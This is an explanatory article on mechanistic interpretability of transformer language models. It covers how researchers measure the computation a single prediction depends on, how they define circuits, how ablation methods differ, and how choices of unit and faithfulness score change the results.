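# How much computation a language model uses for a prediction, and whether a small circuit suffices

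## What it means to ask how much computation a prediction uses

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues, one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Most such models are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar layers. A *dense* transformer uses all of its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, for every token. A given prediction may depend on only some of that computation. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks work, estimate how much a prediction needs by switching off parts of the model and checking whether the model still makes it.

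A common test case is the phrase "The keys to the cabinet". The next word should be "are", because the subject, "keys", is plural, even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular.

### One token's path through a transformer

A transformer starts by turning each token into a vector, its *embedding*. The embedding is the initial value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. In Pythia-1b, a small open model, this vector has 2,048 entries. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) studies this same phrase in Pythia-1b.

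Two kinds of component do the adding. An *attention head* moves information between positions: a head at "cabinet" can read the streams at "keys" and the other earlier words, weight them, and add a blend of what it reads to the stream at "cabinet". A *feed-forward layer* works on one position only. It consists of neurons, 8,192 per layer in Pythia-1b, and each neuron adds a fixed vector of its own, scaled by how strongly it responds to the current stream. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the whole step as

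$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $h_i^l$ is the stream at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a_i^l$ is what the attention heads add and $f_i^l$ is what the feed-forward layer adds. After the last layer, the *unembedding* matrix converts the stream at the final position into one score per vocabulary token, a *logit*. The softmax function (exponentiate every score, then divide by the total) turns the logits into the next-token distribution.

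An experimenter can measure how much computation a prediction uses because layers only add to the residual stream. The final vector is the embedding plus the contributions of the model's components, so the experimenter can remove one contribution and run the rest. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) also states as a proposition that the residual stream is the only route by which components communicate across layers and positions.

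The main route to "are" in Pythia-1b is unusually easy to follow. Neurons at "keys" strengthen a signal for the plural, one attention head in the fourteenth of the sixteen layers carries it to "cabinet", and neurons in the last two layers convert it into a preference for the plural verb.

### Why counting arithmetic does not help

The cost of a forward pass (one run of the model, from input to prediction) is easy to work out. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) puts it at roughly

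$$C \approx 2N + 2\,n_{\text{layer}}\,n_{\text{ctx}}\,d_{\text{model}}$$

operations per token. $N$ is the number of parameters outside the embeddings, and the factor of two stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The other term covers attention and grows with the length of the context, $n_{\text{ctx}}$. For a model with seven billion parameters the first term comes to 14 billion operations. In a model of the usual proportions the attention term catches up only when the context is twelve times as long as the residual stream is wide, which for a width of 4,096 means about 49,000 tokens. Nothing in the formula refers to what the text says. An easy continuation costs as much as a hard one at the same place in the text.

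Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, but how many they use is a design decision and doesn't vary with the difficulty of the prediction. They replace a feed-forward layer with many parallel ones, the *experts*, and a small learned router sends each token to a few of them. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) gives the example of a layer with 128 experts, of which a token uses four. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) documents a model with 31.7 billion parameters, about 3.3 billion of which are active for any one token. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers runs six of 128 routed experts per token. The router picks which six, but a comma gets as many as the last digit of a long sum. A prediction can also depend on more parameters than the active count, because attention heads read from earlier positions,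 where the tokens may have gone through other experts.

### Effective computation, circuits and ablation

*Sparse or Dense?* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the computation a model nominally executes from its *effective computation*, the part that a given output depends on. To measure effective computation, researchers represent the model as a *computational graph*, whose nodes are intermediate states and whose edges are the operations that carry information between them. A *circuit* is a subgraph that researchers propose as the part that produces a behaviour or a prediction. They usually test a proposed circuit by *ablation*, which means switching off a part of the model by replacing its output with zero, an average, or a value from another input.

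Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) explain in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* how to test a circuit, using the phrase "The keys on the cabinet". They run the model on this phrase, keeping the normal values on the circuit's edges and giving every other edge the value it has when the model reads the singular "The key on the cabinet". If the model still prefers "are" to "is" by about the same amount, the circuit is *sufficient* for that preference. If ablating only the circuit changes the preference, the circuit is *necessary*.

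A circuit can be necessary or sufficient to different degrees, and authors do not always use the two words the same way. Yao and colleagues tested a circuit of 18 neurons and one attention head in Pythia-1b. In the intact model, the correct verb form beats the wrong one by 3.48 in log-probability, which makes it about 32 times as likely. Replacing the circuit's activations with their averages shrinks the gap to 0.76, which makes the correct form only about twice as likely. The circuit therefore accounts for 78% of the gap, which Yao and colleagues report as its necessity.

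Their sufficiency score, 83%, comes from a different experiment. They gave the circuit the activations it has on the sentence with the other grammatical number and left everything else unchanged. The gap moved from +3.48 to −2.29, which is 83% of the way to the −3.48 that a real change of subject produces. Because the rest of the network was still running, the experiment shows that these few parts can strongly influence the choice of verb, but not that they could make the choice with everything else ablated, which is what "sufficient" means in most work on circuits. Yao and colleagues preferred to swap activations because "everything else" is hard to define exactly, especially when testing single components. They also do not present the circuit as the complete mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition carry number information too.

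A part can be necessary without being close to sufficient. One example is the first feed-forward layer at the subject noun. Ablating it does such general damage that Yao and colleagues left it out of their comparison. When a model has two routes to the same answer, each can be sufficient without being necessary. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports cases of this in a model built to be easy to analyse. A median of 12 neurons was enough for a score of 0.95 on *faithfulness*, which measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's. Yet on some prompts, the predicted token kept much of its probability after the small circuit was ablated.

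### How much, and whether anyone could study it

People who ask whether a model's computation is "sparse" tend to confuse two questions. The first is how much of the network a prediction needs, which has a numerical answer. The second is whether some part that suffices for the prediction is small enough for a person to study, which also depends on what the person can do with that part.

A small fraction of a model's computation can still be too large for a person to explain. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) count every contribution from one token to another through one attention head as a separate edge. On that count, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer, reading 100 tokens, has 5,022,103 edges. They find that about 0.1% of the graph is enough to recover the model's most likely next token, and they describe the computation as pervasively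 sparse (their *Sparse or Dense?*, from the same year, concluded that it is generally dense). But 0.1% of the graph is still about 5,000 edges for a single token of output, too many to explain one at a time. They rank edges by the size of the vector each one carries and don't claim to find the smallest possible subgraph, so the true figure may be lower. It would have to be lower by a factor of about a hundred before a person could draw and label the subgraph.

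A person can sometimes understand even a large set of parts by grouping them by what they do. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, studied how Qwen3-4B, a model with 1,152 attention heads, labels a sentence after seeing a few examples with arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar". They kept 189 heads, along with the late feed-forward layers, at the position where the model gives its answer, and replaced the output of all the other heads there. The model still favoured the right label. That is 16% of the heads, too many to call a small circuit, and each head looks dispensable on its own. Losing the most important of the "reader" heads, which fetch the labels of matching examples, shifts the odds between the two labels by about 9%. But the heads fall into a handful of groups with recognisable jobs, so a person can keep an account of them in mind and check it. For example,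 about ninety heads are readers, and about two dozen push the model away from whichever label appeared last.

The figure of 189 covers only the step in which the model reads the stored labels, because all positions before the answer ran intact. The circuit also favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does. With one kind of label, the full model favours it by 0.55 in log-probability, and the circuit alone favours it by 0.89 more than that, because the ablated heads on balance lowered the model's preference for the right answer. Gao and Gao treat this as a success, since the task is to choose the right label. Someone who wanted the circuit to reproduce the model's probabilities would call it a sizeable error, so researchers need to justify how they score a circuit.

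### Where the questions came from

The question of amount is the older one. It comes from engineers who wanted networks to use less computation and didn't need to understand how the reduced networks worked. Kervadec and colleagues trace it to work on pruning (deleting parameters from a trained network) by LeCun and colleagues in 1989. Thirty years later, Frankle and Carbin proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a dense, randomly initialised network contains a sparse subnetwork that can match the full network when trained by itself. Later pruning methods choose what to skip separately for each input. *Sparse or Dense?* reports that Liu and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a language model could skip more than 80% of its attention heads and 95% of its feed-forward neurons this way with minimal loss.

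*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to find a part of a model that a person can understand. The researchers gave GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary", the indirect object. Working backwards from the logits, they found 26 attention heads in seven classes that together find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. These are 18% of the model's heads, or 1.1% if each head is counted separately at each token position. The circuit also relies on feed-forward layers, which neither figure includes. Wang and colleagues left all of these layers in place when they tested the circuit, although their early experiments had shown that the model cannot do the task when all the feed-forward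 layers after the first are removed.

Wang and colleagues set three criteria for such a circuit, and later work still uses them. A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model. On average the full model scores "Mary" above "John" by 3.56 logits, and the circuit alone reaches 87% of that. A circuit is complete if it contains everything the model uses for the task, in which case removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model should hurt both equally. Removing random heads or whole classes of heads revealed no worrying gap, but a search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal left the two as much as 3.09 logits apart, so the circuit failed the hardest test of completeness. A circuit is minimal if it contains nothing superfluous. For every head, they found a situation in which losing it changed the result by at least 1% of the original difference. Faithfulness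 alone would have been a poor guide, because a smaller circuit that omitted two of the seven classes matched the full model more closely than theirs did.

### Why interpretability depends on the answer

Circuit analysis assumes that a small subgraph performs most of the computation, so Kervadec and colleagues call sparsity a prerequisite for applying it meaningfully. If a prediction draws on most of the network, a diagram of a few dozen components doesn't accurately describe the model. Hanna and colleagues similarly argue that faithfulness justifies studying an individual circuit in place of the model, and that an unfaithful circuit can mislead.

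Kervadec and colleagues say that monitoring, debugging and safety auditing need a true picture of how information flows through a model. For example, an auditor who finds the heads behind some unwanted behaviour would want to know whether disabling them will end it. It may not, because other heads can take over. Wang and colleagues identified the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the right name into the output and knocked them all out at once. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because heads that do not normally do this job started doing it.

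## Choosing what to count

A claim that a prediction needs 1% of a model is incomplete without a unit, which could be layers, attention heads, neurons, connections or individual weights. The same circuit can be a tiny share of the model by one count and a large share by another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) notes that researchers still debate what counts as a component, and Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, calls the level of detail a modelling choice.

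### From whole layers to single weights

The coarsest unit is a whole layer. GPT-2 small has only 12, so an experimenter can delete each one in turn. *Sparse or Dense?*, by Kervadec and colleagues, cites a 2024 study in which Lad and colleagues found that models perform well without a middle layer but badly without an early or late one. Deleting layers shows at what depth the essential computation happens but not what it is, since a layer in which one neuron matters looks the same as a layer in which they all do.

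Most circuit studies count attention heads and feed-forward layers. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 12 feed-forward layers. Khadka adds the token input and the logits, for a total of 158 nodes, and draws an edge from each node to every later node that can read its output. A head has three inputs: the query and the key determine which positions it reads, and the value determines what it copies. Khadka counts the three separately and gets roughly 32,000 edges (32,491 exactly). Counting a single input per head would give 11,611.

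At this level, researchers can often assign each part a role, as Wang and colleagues did with their 26 heads. But *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) argues for using units smaller than heads, because one head frequently does several unrelated things and many behaviours depend on a few neurons rather than a whole layer. Counting components also hides differences in size. In GPT-2 small, one feed-forward layer has as many parameters as 24 heads, yet each counts as one component. This matters because feed-forward layers appear in circuits so often. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) reports that they are about 4% of the nodes in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit.

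Counting edges is stricter than counting nodes, because a head may send its output to dozens of later parts when only two of them matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task, in which the text contains "A B C D" and later "A B C", and the model should produce "D". Keeping every edge that leaves a selected node, instead of only the selected edges, raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. If a circuit performs well only with those extra edges, the working circuit is much larger than the list of selected edges.

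The single neuron is a finer unit. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) counts each feed-forward neuron as a component, along with each *channel* of an attention head, which is one entry of the vector that the head carries between positions. Neurons and channels are directly comparable because each adds a fixed output vector scaled by a single number. Each layer of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons and 768 channels, for 46,080 components in the whole model. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit discovery, supports both the coarser and finer levels. The finer search takes more computation, but it returns the exact parts that an engineer could then prune or fine-tune. Some studies mix the levels, as *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) does by counting whole heads alongside single neurons.

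Li and Subramani compared circuits made of attention heads and feed-forward layers with circuits made of neurons, on six tasks and five models. For each input, they kept the 10% of parts that scored highest. With one of their two scoring methods, a median of 89% of each input's circuit of heads and layers consisted of parts that recurred in at least half of the inputs for that task. But ablating a different task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own, so one could learn little about a particular task from these circuits. For neurons, the median was 4%, so the circuits changed from one input to the next, but ablating a task's own neurons hurt performance on it far more than ablating another task's.

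The smallest unit to count is a single weight, and GPT-2 small has about 85 million of them outside its embeddings. Counting weights is useful for storing a smaller model but less useful for explaining a prediction. The weights are the same at every token, so a list of the important ones doesn't show where in the sentence the model used them. *Beyond Patching* (2026) groups weights into architectural units, so that the matrices that determine what a head copies and writes form one unit. Other researchers learn new units from the model before counting, such as features or the pieces of weight matrices in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

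### Counting every route between tokens

A graph of heads and layers doesn't show which word a head read from. The graph in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, with its 5,022,103 edges, does. A head's output at one position is a sum of vectors, one for each token it reads, so Kervadec and colleagues can split it exactly. In a model with $H$ heads per layer, the residual stream at position $i$ after the attention step of layer $l$ is

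$$z_i^l = h_i^l + \sum_{k=1}^{H}\sum_{j \le i} \phi^{l,k}(h_i^l, h_j^l)$$

where $\phi^{l,k}(h_i^l, h_j^l)$ is the vector that head $k$ moves from token $j$ to token $i$. Every combination of head, source and target gives one attention edge. The stream $h_i^l$ that passes straight through gives a residual edge. The feed-forward step then adds one edge for its own output and another residual edge for the stream that bypasses it.

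The published example has 32 layers, 32 heads per layer and 100 tokens. A token can read itself and everything before it, so there are 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 pairs of source and target. In the last layer only the final position matters, because the prediction uses nothing else. The total is

$$31 \times 32 \times 5{,}050 \;+\; 32 \times 100 \;+\; 3 \times (31 \times 100 + 1) \;=\; 5{,}022{,}103$$

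The first term counts the attention edges in the first 31 layers, and the second counts those in the last layer, where 32 heads bring vectors from 100 tokens to a single position. The third term counts the remaining edges, two residual and one feed-forward for each of the 3,101 combinations of layer and position. Kervadec and colleagues give only the total, which this breakdown reproduces exactly.

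A researcher can use this graph to find that a prediction depends on the information a head moves from "keys" but not on the information the same head moves from "the". The graph doesn't show what happens inside a feed-forward layer, because it represents the layer as one edge per position, however many neurons the layer has.

### A share of edges is not a share of the model

Attention accounts for 5,012,800 of the edges in the example, or 99.8%. The feed-forward layers account for 3,101, or about 0.06%, although they hold around two-thirds of the parameters in a typically proportioned model. A circuit could therefore include every feed-forward layer at every position and still contain only about 0.06% of the edges.

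This matters for the core that Kervadec and colleagues found, which is about 0.1% of the graph. Only about half of its edges are attention edges, while about 20% are feed-forward edges and 30% residual. If that mix held in the 100-token example, the core would contain about 1,000 of the 3,101 feed-forward edges. It would then account for nearly a third of the feed-forward computation and a little over a fifth of the arithmetic in the forward pass, which would make it about five times smaller than the model rather than a thousand times smaller.

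The percentage also depends on the length of the input, because the number of attention edges grows roughly with the square of the length, while the number of other edges grows only in proportion to it. The same model has 55,813 edges for a 10-token input and about 497 million for a 1,000-token input, so 0.1% of the graph is 56 edges at 10 tokens and 497,000 at 1,000. The core could not keep the same mix of edges at 1,000 tokens, because 20% of the 497,000 would have to be feed-forward edges, and that is more than three times as many as the graph contains.

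The conversion is easier to follow with a smaller circuit. Suppose the example model handles "The keys to the cabinet" at the end of a 100-token text much as Pythia-1b does. One feed-forward layer acts at "keys", one head in layer 28 carries the result to "cabinet", and the last two feed-forward layers turn it into a preference for "are". The circuit also needs the residual edges that connect these steps, 54 at "keys" and 64 at "cabinet". Assume the residual stream has 4,096 entries and each feed-forward layer has 16,384 neurons. The figures below are calculated from these dimensions, not measurements from any paper.

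| What is counted | In the circuit | In the model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-wise edges | 122 | 5,022,103 | 0.0024% |
| Arithmetic operations | 0.81 billion | 1,288 billion | 0.063% |
| Heads and feed-forward layers | 4 | 1,056 | 0.38% |
| Parameters outside the embeddings | 0.40 billion | 6.44 billion | 6.3% |
| Single neurons and attention channels | 49,280 | 655,360 | 7.5% |

All five shares are correct, though the largest is about 3,000 times the smallest. The share of parameters is high because a feed-forward layer's weights count in full even if the circuit uses them at only one position. The share of operations is about a hundred times lower because the full model applies its weights at all 100 positions. The result also depends on whether we count whole layers or individual neurons. If the circuit needed only ten neurons in each of the three feed-forward layers, its share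 of the parameters would drop from 6.3% to 0.04%. Lengthening the text from 100 to 1,000 tokens would cut the share of edges about a hundredfold but leave the share of parameters unchanged.

The same caution applies to benchmarks. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares circuit-finding methods at several fixed sizes, the smallest being 0.1% of the edges. For GPT-2 small, that would be about 32 edges in Khadka's graph but 671 in a token-wise graph of a 100-token input.

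### Contributions that cancel

Some studies don't report what fraction of the parts a circuit contains, but how many parts it takes to account for most of the output. That number depends on how they add up the output. A component can raise the logit of the predicted token or lower it, and Oskin compares three ways of handling the signs. If $\kappa_u$ is the contribution of component $u$, the total can be

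$$\sum_u \kappa_u, \qquad \sum_u \max(\kappa_u, 0) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \sum_u |\kappa_u|$$

which are the net contribution, the positive contributions alone, and the sum of all the sizes regardless of sign. Imagine a model in which one component contributes +10, forty contribute +1 each and forty contribute −1 each. The net is 10, so the first component alone is enough to reach 90% of it. The positive contributions sum to 50, and reaching 90% of that takes 36 components. The sizes sum to 90, and reaching 90% of that takes 72.

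Real models behave much like this. Oskin trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture and examined 115 of its predictions. Out of 46,080 components, the median number needed to reach 90% was 53 (0.1%) with the net total, 11,974 (26%) with the positive total and 23,971 (52%) with the absolute total. Oskin prefers the net total, arguing that most of the opposing contributions are a by-product of how the model carries information between layers rather than evidence for another answer.

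That is a reasonable way to describe which components push the answer up. But the count of 53 leaves out 46,027 other components, whose contributions are large and mostly cancel. Only an ablation, not a sum of contributions, can show whether the prediction would stay the same without them.

### One position or all of them

Researchers also have to decide at which tokens to count a part, and whether to count it separately at each one. The 26-head circuit of Wang and colleagues, for example, is a much smaller share of the model when each head counts separately at each position. For the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) counts heads only at the last token. This made it feasible to test all 16,384 subsets of 14 heads, each on 2,048 pairs of prompts. The smallest sufficient set had three heads. The study tested sufficiency by swapping head outputs between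 prompts, as in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, so the result doesn't show that the other 23 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit are unnecessary.

A count at one position leaves out the work done at earlier tokens. In the table's circuit, it would include the head that reads from "keys" and the last two feed-forward layers, but not the feed-forward layer at "keys" that supplies what the head reads. Oskin's ablation tests have the same scope, since they keep a few components at the position of the prediction while the rest of the sequence runs normally. Oskin warns that the model needs more than those few components. Such a count is suitable for studying how the model finishes a prediction, but measuring all the computation the prediction needs requires counting every position.

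Bayat Makou and colleagues include all positions but don't distinguish between them, so an edge in their circuits is active at every token or at none. This keeps the circuit description short, but the circuit may include computation that the prediction doesn't need. They say they can't rule out that different positions use different parts of the circuit.

### One input or a whole task

Kervadec and colleagues extract a separate subgraph for every input, which suits ordinary text, where successive predictions may have little in common. Most circuit studies look for one circuit that serves a whole task, such as finding the indirect object. Franco, Rohr and colleagues traced that task one prompt at a time in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026). Their circuits for GPT-2 small averaged about 85 nodes and 154 edges and fell into distinct groups according to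 the order of the names in the prompt. In Pythia-160M, smaller changes in wording separated the groups. A single circuit for the whole task would have blended these groups.

The size of a task circuit also depends on how researchers combine the circuits found for single inputs. Li and Subramani include a part if it appears in at least a chosen percentage of those circuits. Heads and feed-forward layers that appear in every input's circuit still make up 39% of each one on average, so a strict threshold works for them. But almost no neurons appear in 85% or more of the circuits. At that threshold, the task would seem to need almost no neurons, even though each input's circuit contained 10% of them. Including every neuron that any input used would make the task circuit larger than any of the single-input circuits.

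## Choosing how to remove the rest and how to score the result

To test whether a circuit is sufficient, a researcher has to choose what replaces every part of the model outside the circuit, since a transformer can't run with gaps in it. The researcher also has to choose a score for comparing the circuit's output with the full model's. The same circuit can pass or fail depending on these two choices.

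### What takes the place of a removed part

The simplest replacement is a vector of zeros. *Zero ablation* tests whether the model would still make the prediction if the part wrote nothing to the residual stream. But a head might add nearly the same vector on every input, and later layers might have come to depend on it during training. Zeroing the head removes that constant along with any information about the sentence, so the prediction can fail simply because the later layers receive a stream unlike any in training. Zeros make more sense for the learned features that some studies count instead of heads. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, point out that such a feature is active only when it moves part of the model's state away from its average, so zero is its usual value.

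*Mean ablation* replaces a part's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes whatever varies across the prompts and keeps whatever they share. Suppose the prompts are like "The keys to the cabinet", with singular subjects in half of them. Mean ablation then tests whether the circuit can supply the number of the verb while the other parts carry only what the prompts have in common. The average may also be a value that the part never outputs. For example, if a head writes one vector for singular subjects and another for plural ones, the average is halfway between them.

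Copying the value from another prompt avoids that problem, because the model does produce that value. *Resample ablation* picks the other prompt at random from the same task, while *counterfactual ablation* pairs each prompt with a near-copy that changes or removes the answer, such as "The key to the cabinet". Some authors call both methods resampling. The counterfactual test is hard to pass because the circuit has to produce "are" while every other part of the model carries the signal for "is". The combination of values is also unrealistic, even though each value is realistic, because no sentence makes the subject plural in some parts of the model and singular in others.

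The replacement can even determine which parts belong to the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined tiny transformers that a compiler had built from known programs. One of them outputs, at each position, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It uses one edge, from the input to an attention head, only to get each token's position. Zeroing this edge removes the positions, so the edge belongs in the circuit, but resampling it (copying its value from another input) preserves them, so by that test the edge doesn't belong. Earlier researchers had treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct one, and three search methods based on resampling had failed to recover it fully. When Miller and colleagues took the resampling circuit as correct and adapted two of the methods to work on edges, all three recovered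 it perfectly.

They conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is undefined until the researcher specifies the ablation. For the Mary-and-John task, they recommend ablating with zeros if the circuit should include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all, and with averages if the researcher takes that behavior as given.

Matched prompts are hard to construct outside such tasks, because they usually share all but a few tokens and someone has to decide which difference matters. In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec and colleagues studied ordinary Wikipedia sentences, which have no natural opposite, so they used zeros instead. They acknowledge that zeros can push activations outside their normal range. As a check, they also removed attention edges before the softmax inside each head, so that the head spread its attention over the remaining tokens, and got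 consistent results. However, this check covers only attention edges, and about half of the edges in their 0.1% core are of other kinds.

### Learning the replacement

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement does damage. *Deletion* is the loss of information about the input, which is what an ablation is supposed to measure. *Spoofing* is the insertion of misleading information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts it in a state that no training input produced. To keep spoofing low, they replace a component $A$ with whichever constant does the least harm:

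$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x,a),\, M(x)\big)$$

Here $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output on input $x$ when the component has the value $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far that output is from the full model's. In practice, they start from the mean and improve the constant by gradient descent. They call the method *optimal ablation* and prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can do less damage on average. A random replacement is a mixture of constants, so its average damage is an average of theirs and can't be lower than that of the best constant.

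"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" compares the damage each method did to the Mary-and-John task when single heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small were ablated. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zeros, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as the mean. Since the best constant carries no information about the input, at least 89% of the damage from zeroing the median component came from spoofing rather than from losing information. The best constant did 89% as much damage as counterfactual values, and these two methods ranked the components similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.91. The correlation between zeros and counterfactual values was only 0.59.

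The choice of ablation also affects the error of whole circuits. Li and Janson ran the same circuit search with each kind of ablation. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit's error with learned constants was 32% lower than with counterfactual values, 62% lower than with means and 88% lower than with resampling. For a fixed allowed error, learned constants will therefore give a smaller circuit. Kervadec and colleagues used zeros, so their circuit sizes may well be too high, but nobody has repeated their measurement with a less disruptive ablation.

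Li and Janson also argue that optimal ablation agrees better with careful manual work than other ablations do. When they used it to test the circuit that Wang and colleagues built by hand, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less error than the hand-built one. With the other ablations, the search found circuits that had fewer edges than the hand-built one and 84–85% less error. This supports optimal ablation only if the hand-built circuit is roughly right, and researchers use ablation partly to check whether such circuits are right.

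Learned constants also have drawbacks. The best constant depends on which other parts are missing, so an exact search would have to learn new constants for every candidate circuit, which Li and Janson call intractable for methods that test edges one at a time. The constants are also learned from the task's own prompts. They can't encode whether a particular prompt's answer is Mary or John, but they can encode anything the prompts share, including the fact that a name comes next. Sufficiency under optimal ablation therefore means that the circuit works when the missing parts are replaced with the constants that help it most.

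### Scores for comparing two outputs

Some scores compare the whole next-token distribution, and others compare only one or two tokens. Let $P$ be the full model's distribution and $Q$ the circuit's. The two usual measures of the whole distribution are the total variation distance and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_v |P(v)-Q(v)| \qquad\qquad \mathrm{KL} = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

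For example, with a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, the full model might assign the probabilities (0.50, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10) and the circuit (0.40, 0.05, 0.05, 0.25, 0.25). The total variation distance is half of 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15, or 0.30. This is also the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any group of tokens. The full model gives A, B and C together 80%, and the circuit gives them 50%. The KL divergence, computed with natural logarithms, is about 0.27 nats.

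Kervadec and colleagues prefer total variation because it can't exceed 1 and depends mainly on the likely tokens. KL has no upper limit, and unlikely tokens can dominate it. If the full model gave another token a probability of 1% and the circuit gave it one in a million, that token would add 0.09 nats to the KL, a third of the total above, but would change the total variation by at most 0.01.

*Top-token agreement* only asks whether the most likely token is the same:

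$$\arg\max_v P(v) = \arg\max_v Q(v)$$

The circuit passes, because A leads in both distributions. It would pass even though it has moved B from second place to joint last.

*Recovery of the top k percent* extends this test further down the list. Let $N_k(P)$ be the smallest set of most likely tokens that together hold at least k percent of the probability. On a strict reading, the circuit recovers the top k percent if

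$$N_k(Q) = N_k(P)$$

In the example, both sets contain only A for every k up to 40. At 50, the full model's set still contains only A, but the circuit's set also includes D or E, so recovery stops at 40%. The "top 1%" in such results refers to probability and normally contains one token. Kervadec and colleagues recovered the top 1% with only their core, which is 0.1% of the graph, but needed about 1% of the graph to recover 40% to 60%.

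Most circuit studies use the *logit difference*, which compares a right answer $a$ with a chosen wrong answer $b$. Because of how the softmax works, it equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$m = \ell(a)-\ell(b) = \ln\frac{P(a)}{P(b)}$$

To turn this into a fraction, researchers compare it with its value $m(\varnothing)$ in the *empty circuit*, which is the model with every component ablated. *Normalised faithfulness* is

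$$f = \frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $C$ is the circuit and $M$ is the full model. A score of 0 means that the circuit does no better than the empty one, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model's logit difference.

Suppose that the empty circuit in the example gives A 28% and each of the other tokens 18%. The scores are then as follows.

| Score | Full model | Circuit | Empty circuit |
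|---|---|---|---|
| Top token | A | A | A |
| Total variation from the full model | 0 | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| KL divergence from the full model (nats) | 0 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Top share of probability recovered | 100% | 40% | 28% |
| Logit difference, A over B | 0.92 | 2.08 | 0.44 |
| Logit difference, A over D | 1.61 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Normalised faithfulness, A over B | 1 | 3.45 | 0 |
| Normalised faithfulness, A over D | 1 | 0.02 | 0 |

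The circuit's preference for A is more than three times the full model's if a researcher chooses B as the wrong answer, but the circuit appears to explain almost nothing if the researcher chooses D. Even a perfect faithfulness of 1 guarantees little about the prediction. For example, a circuit that gives A through E probabilities of (0.25, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05, 0.55) keeps the full model's ratio of A to B exactly, so it scores 1 for that pair, but it predicts E.

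In *Sparse or Dense?*, Kervadec and colleagues urge researchers to score the whole distribution wherever possible. They report that heavy pruning often preserves the top token while flattening the rest, which can lead to repetitive text when the model samples its words. This advice matters less for studying how the model chooses between "are" and "is", since an error in the probability of "were" is irrelevant to that question. But the logit difference between the two words can only support a claim about that choice, and doesn't show that the circuit is enough to produce the prediction.

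### Why faithfulness can exceed 1

Subtracting 1 from the formula shows where high scores come from:

$$f-1 = \frac{m(C)-m(M)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

The numerator is positive when the parts left out of the circuit would, on balance, have lowered the preference for the answer. A small denominator makes the excess larger. For example, Gao and Gao's circuit favoured the right label more strongly than the full model did, and its score would be about 2.6 with no floor subtracted.

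Hanna and Mueller found a more extreme case in Pythia-70m when they studied garden-path sentences, which lead a reader to expect one structure but turn out to have another. The model might continue "After the politician signed the bill" with a comma, which makes the bill what the politician signed, or with "was", which makes the bill the subject of a new clause. They measured the difference between the two continuations and found a circuit of 65 learned features with a faithfulness of 3.48. For sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", where the two continuations are "was" and a full stop, a circuit of 155 features scored 0.20.

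They explain the 3.48 as a sign of missing features, probably many of those that support the garden-path reading, so it doesn't indicate more than complete success. As they added more features to the circuit, the score slowly approached 1, though not steadily, and getting close took many hundreds of features. Their averaging may also have contributed, because they took the mean of the ratios for each sentence, and a few sentences with small denominators could have raised it. They don't claim to have found the full mechanism, and use the circuit only to study the most influential features.

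### One circuit under several procedures

Miller and colleagues measured how much such details affect a published result. They list six choices that define an ablation experiment: the size of the parts, whether to ablate nodes or edges, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to corrupt a normal run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The seven earlier studies they compared each used a different combination.

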